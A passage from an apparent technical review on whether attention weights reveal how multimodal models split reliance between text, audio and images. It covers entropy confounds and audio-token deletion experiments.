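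However, nobody changed the attention in this comparison, so the cause is uncertain. The questions come from 25 templates, and average accuracy ranges from 33% on the hardest to 92% on the easiest. If the easier templates had longer recordings or less text, attention would be more evenly spread on them even if the spread had no effect on the answers. Comparing correct and incorrect answers within each template would remove much of this problem. Mukherjee and colleagues also left video out of the entropy calculation because it needed too much memory.

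Entropy measures how concentrated attention is but doesn't identify the modality that received it. A split of 70% text, 15% audio and 15% images has the same entropy as 15% text, 70% audio and 15% images. The entropy finding therefore can't validate a claim that text contributed 70% of an answer.

### Ranking tokens within the audio

Attention has also done well at ranking parts of a recording. Park and colleagues predicted each audio token's attention from the encoder's output, then deleted audio tokens and measured how much performance fell. It fell most when they deleted the tokens predicted to receive the most attention. Because they changed the input, this is better evidence of an effect than a correlation between attention and correct answers.

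Such a ranking would be useful for shortening recordings or finding important passages. It doesn't always hold for other inputs, since Kang and colleagues blocked the image patches that acted as attention sinks with hardly any loss. It also doesn't measure the split between text and audio, because halving the weight of every audio token would leave their order unchanged. The ranking could be perfect whether audio's total share was 15% or 85%.
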